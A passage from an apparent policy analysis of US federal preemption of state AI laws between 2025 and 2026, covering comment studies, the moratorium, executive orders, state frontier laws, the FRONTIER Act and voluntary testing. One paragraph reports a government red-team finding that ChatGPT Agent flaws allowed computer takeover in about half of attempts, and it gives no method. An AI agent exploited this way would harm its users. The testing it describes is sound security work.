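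*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the most careful of the three studies, examines the evidence cited in public comments on 40 AI-related requests and proposals from ten federal agencies. The researchers discarded submissions of less than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns, and attachments, which left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract the citations and checked a sample of its output against citations they had marked by hand.

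Because longer comments tend to cite more sources, Tran and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for length and for differences between organizations and between requests. At equal length, trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times, and universities 2.4 times. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites, while the trade associations that often represent them cited far more law and government material.

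Tran and colleagues take this as "clear evidence" that businesses advocate for a particular policy and rely on their status and experience. That goes somewhat further than their data, because they did not record what each comment asked for or how it used a source. A company may know its own compliance costs without being able to cite a study, and a comment full of citations can still be one-sided. The sample also covers much more than the request that OpenAI answered. Still, the pattern fits the case for preemption in the March filings. Companies that knew their own costs could have reported them there, but none of the main ones did.

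### Public opinion

The 9,313 comments from individuals came from people who chose to write, so they can't be treated as a poll, and nearly all were about copyright. Migineishvili and colleagues note that surveys of representative samples show most people are more concerned than optimistic about AI's effect on everyday life. But a worried voter could want a state law now or a stronger federal law later, so this concern is not evidence for or against preemption.

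In a memo published by the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden infers public opinion from state AI laws. He finds that states led by both parties have passed laws with similar aims, such as transparency, safety and accountability, and concludes that Americans increasingly agree on how to govern AI. This is indirect evidence at best, because legislators answer to lobbyists and party leaders as well as voters, and a study of enacted laws leaves out every bill that failed. Agreement among states could also support a federal law modeled on what they have in common, and Hayden accepts that narrowly written preemption could be useful.

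Answers to a direct poll question about preemption can depend on how the question describes it. The same person could reasonably answer no to "Should Congress stop states from regulating AI for ten years?", which describes a loss of protection, and yes to "Should the country have one national AI standard instead of 50 different ones?", which describes a replacement. The first question is closer to the moratorium that Congress considered in 2025, since, as Alvarez points out, the moratorium offered no federal protections in return. Neither question describes OpenAI's proposal, which would have exempted companies from some state rules if they volunteered for federal tests. To measure support for that proposal, a pollster would have to tell people that the tests were voluntary.

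## What governments and companies did after the filings

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any law preempting state AI rules. A broad moratorium failed in July 2025, and the administration then tried funding threats and lawsuits. The main bills of 2026 combined narrower preemption with binding federal duties. The voluntary half of OpenAI's proposal got further, because companies agreed to federal tests and later to outside audits. They received no exemption from state law in return.

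### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that made AI easier to adopt. That was far broader than a request about frontier model security. For instance, it would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its act on discrimination.

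The moratorium Congress was considering would have replaced these laws with "essentially nothing", according to LawAI, a legal research institute. It would have given companies the exemption OpenAI wanted without requiring them to share information or submit models for testing, as OpenAI had offered to do.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, and negotiators then shortened the moratorium to five years. After that compromise collapsed, the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Cruz and other supporters of preemption voted for removal once they had lost, so the margin overstates the opposition. House leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill that autumn and gave up in early December.

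### Funding threats and lawsuits

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which took a less direct approach. The plan instructs agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. The same passage promises not to interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The plan doesn't name any state law that would count as burdensome. It neither overrode state laws nor replaced them with federal rules, so a state could keep its law and risk losing funding.

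On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over in a federal broadband program after networks are built. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. That is correct, but a lawsuit or a loss of funds can still make a state reconsider its laws.

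The main test was in Colorado, where the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over the state's AI Act. The state rewrote the act before any court ruled. On 14 May 2026 Governor Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Companies therefore got relief in Colorado, but from the state legislature. The lawsuits may have added pressure, but they can't fully explain the change, because Polis had long disliked the original act and the legislature had already postponed it once.

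In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill that the White House called "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator despite the White House's opposition to his bill.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law. The implied preemption theory looks weak for AI because Congress has not enacted much of a regulatory scheme for state law to conflict with. At the end of November the statement was still a proposal, and neither it nor the task force had led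 to a court ruling.

Trump's order also required his advisers to draft recommendations for a federal law that would leave in place state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. The White House published the resulting legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It called on Congress to replace burdensome state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC considered the framework "light on protection". The framework had no legal force, and Congress had not enacted it by December.

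### New state laws and OpenAI's changing request

While the administration was trying to discourage state laws, two large states passed the kind OpenAI had most wanted to avoid. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. SB 53 is less strict than SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability and an annual outside audit.

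Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, just over a week after Trump's order. The law resembles SB 53, but its fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

OpenAI had tried to get its bargain from California directly. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, the company wrote to Newsom asking the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI already had such an agreement and had committed to the code. Lehane had conceded in a March footnote that preemption requires Congress to act, but California could waive its own requirements without Congress.

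California gave OpenAI only a small part of what it asked for. Under SB 53, the state may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. Developers that sign a voluntary testing agreement must still comply with the rest of the law. OpenAI nevertheless welcomed the signed law as a path toward harmonization with the federal government.

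A month later, OpenAI brought up state law again while OSTP was collecting comments on federal rules that held back AI. Lehane (2025) asked the government to work with Congress on protections for companies that partner with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. The protections would include preemption of state laws on "frontier model security and safety". As in March, companies would receive them in exchange for a voluntary partnership. The word "safety" was new, and made it clearer that a law such as SB 53 was a target.

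In other ways the October letter was more modest. Lehane dropped the count of 781 bills and described states as "laboratories for democracy" in areas such as child safety and AI education. The need for Congress, previously mentioned in a footnote, was now part of the request itself. Preemption took up one paragraph of an 11-page letter that was mostly about energy, and the main worry about China was now electricity. Lehane noted that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. He wrote that federal regulation "should not outpace consensus-based standards", which suggests OpenAI was not yet asking for a binding federal law to replace the state ones.

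In March 2025, OpenAI offered only voluntary cooperation. In 2026 it backed the Illinois frontier safety bill, SB 315, and in June of that year it published a blueprint for a federal frontier law. The company may have changed its mind about regulation, or it may have decided that, with state laws now in force, a federal law was the most realistic way to get one set of rules.

### Bills that would replace state frontier laws

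On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people deploy and use them. It would also have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

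The draft would also have required these developers to hire licensed private auditors for a review every six months. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough and whether it was following its own plan. SB 53 has no similar requirement. The sponsors proposed raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year so that it could run the system (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

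Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, and listed only California's AB 2013 and part of a California watermarking law as laws it would preempt. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself draws no such distinction. States would lose their own rules in both cases, though what followed would differ. Federal duties would replace the frontier safety rules, and voluntary federal standards would replace the watermarking rule. Small developers would be entirely free of AB 2013's duty to disclose training data.

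Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn what is now a minimum for state AI laws into a "federal ceiling". Even if the federal rules were as good as California's on the first day, states could not improve on them for three years. On 16 June, 203 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The White House, by contrast, was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

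It was also unclear how far the clause would reach. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law, which would probably survive if it governs how a company offers the chatbot to the public. If complying means changing how the company trains or tests the model before release, a court might treat the law as regulation of development. LawAI opposed passing the bill as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

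The sponsors narrowed the proposed preemption. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. That is a little odd, since "new" obligations would not normally include those in existing state laws, and a court might have to settle the question. AB 2013 seems to fall outside the clause because the training data summaries it requires are not about catastrophic risk.

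Federal oversight became stronger in one respect, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. But only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an auditor to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Other large developers would have an annual check that they were complying with the act.

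Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the draft's preemption, now supported the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation did not support it, pointing out that preemption would start immediately while the auditing market would take years to set up, and that the bill no longer included the three-year limit. The timing objection is a good one, but Congress could address it fairly easily by delaying preemption until the auditors are working.

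Neither chamber had voted on the bill by December. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, require developers to design against catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of unsafe models. They had published no text, so it was impossible to tell which state laws they meant to displace (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

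The November 2026 elections made broad preemption much less likely. Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January 2027, with 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). They would still need five Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and more than that to override a veto by President Trump. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, in the first months of 2027. That forecast depends on Trump signing a kind of law his White House has resisted.

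On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. This would answer Carson's objection, but it would give the companies much less than they had asked for in March 2025. A developer would still have to follow the strictest state's law, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

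### Voluntary testing and the September 2026 accord

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued to test AI systems under voluntary agreements with companies. That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. In about half of attempts, an attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could have taken over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is a good example of what a voluntary partnership can achieve, at least when the company wants to fix the problem.

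In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for developers to share certain frontier models with the government for security testing before release. The administration later renamed CAISI again, using "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI in general. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask what testing the center still does and whether staff changes have weakened it.

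The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies thus promised outside audits, which OpenAI had not offered in its March 2025 letter. The commitments are voluntary, and the first deadline had not passed as of early December.

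None of these arrangements gave companies relief from state law. WilmerHale advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments are consistent with their obligations under state law, which implies that those obligations still apply. The federal government therefore got much of the cooperation OpenAI had offered without granting the relief OpenAI had asked for in return. This weakens the argument that companies need an exemption before they will cooperate, although some may have signed in the hope of a federal law later.

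### Lobbying, election money and the influence of the filings

The companies made their requests before the moratorium, the Action Plan and the executive order, but that sequence is weak evidence that the requests caused them. Before OpenAI wrote its letter, Vance had promised a light regulatory approach and a House task force had raised the possibility of preemption. Adam Thierer, then at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a "learning period" moratorium on AI regulation in May 2024. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, but almost everyone in the debate was using the word "patchwork" by then, so the wording is weak evidence of the companies' influence.

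The policies also differ considerably from OpenAI's proposal. The moratorium required nothing of companies, the Action Plan and the order relied on funding threats that OpenAI had not suggested, and the 2026 bills made safety duties compulsory. The distinctive part of the March letter was its proposal to exempt only companies that volunteered for testing, and no measure did this. The filings might still have encouraged officials who already wanted preemption, but such influence would be hard to detect.

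Companies also made their case to Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be very hard to comply with 50 different sets of rules. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument", and the company endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed.

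In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee that favors a single national AI policy, with more than $100 million in commitments. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These pledges and donations cover many races, so they do not measure spending on preemption in particular. The larger sum did not obviously bring more influence. Hashim writes that Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered in the November election, in South Carolina, while committees that favor AI safety did well.
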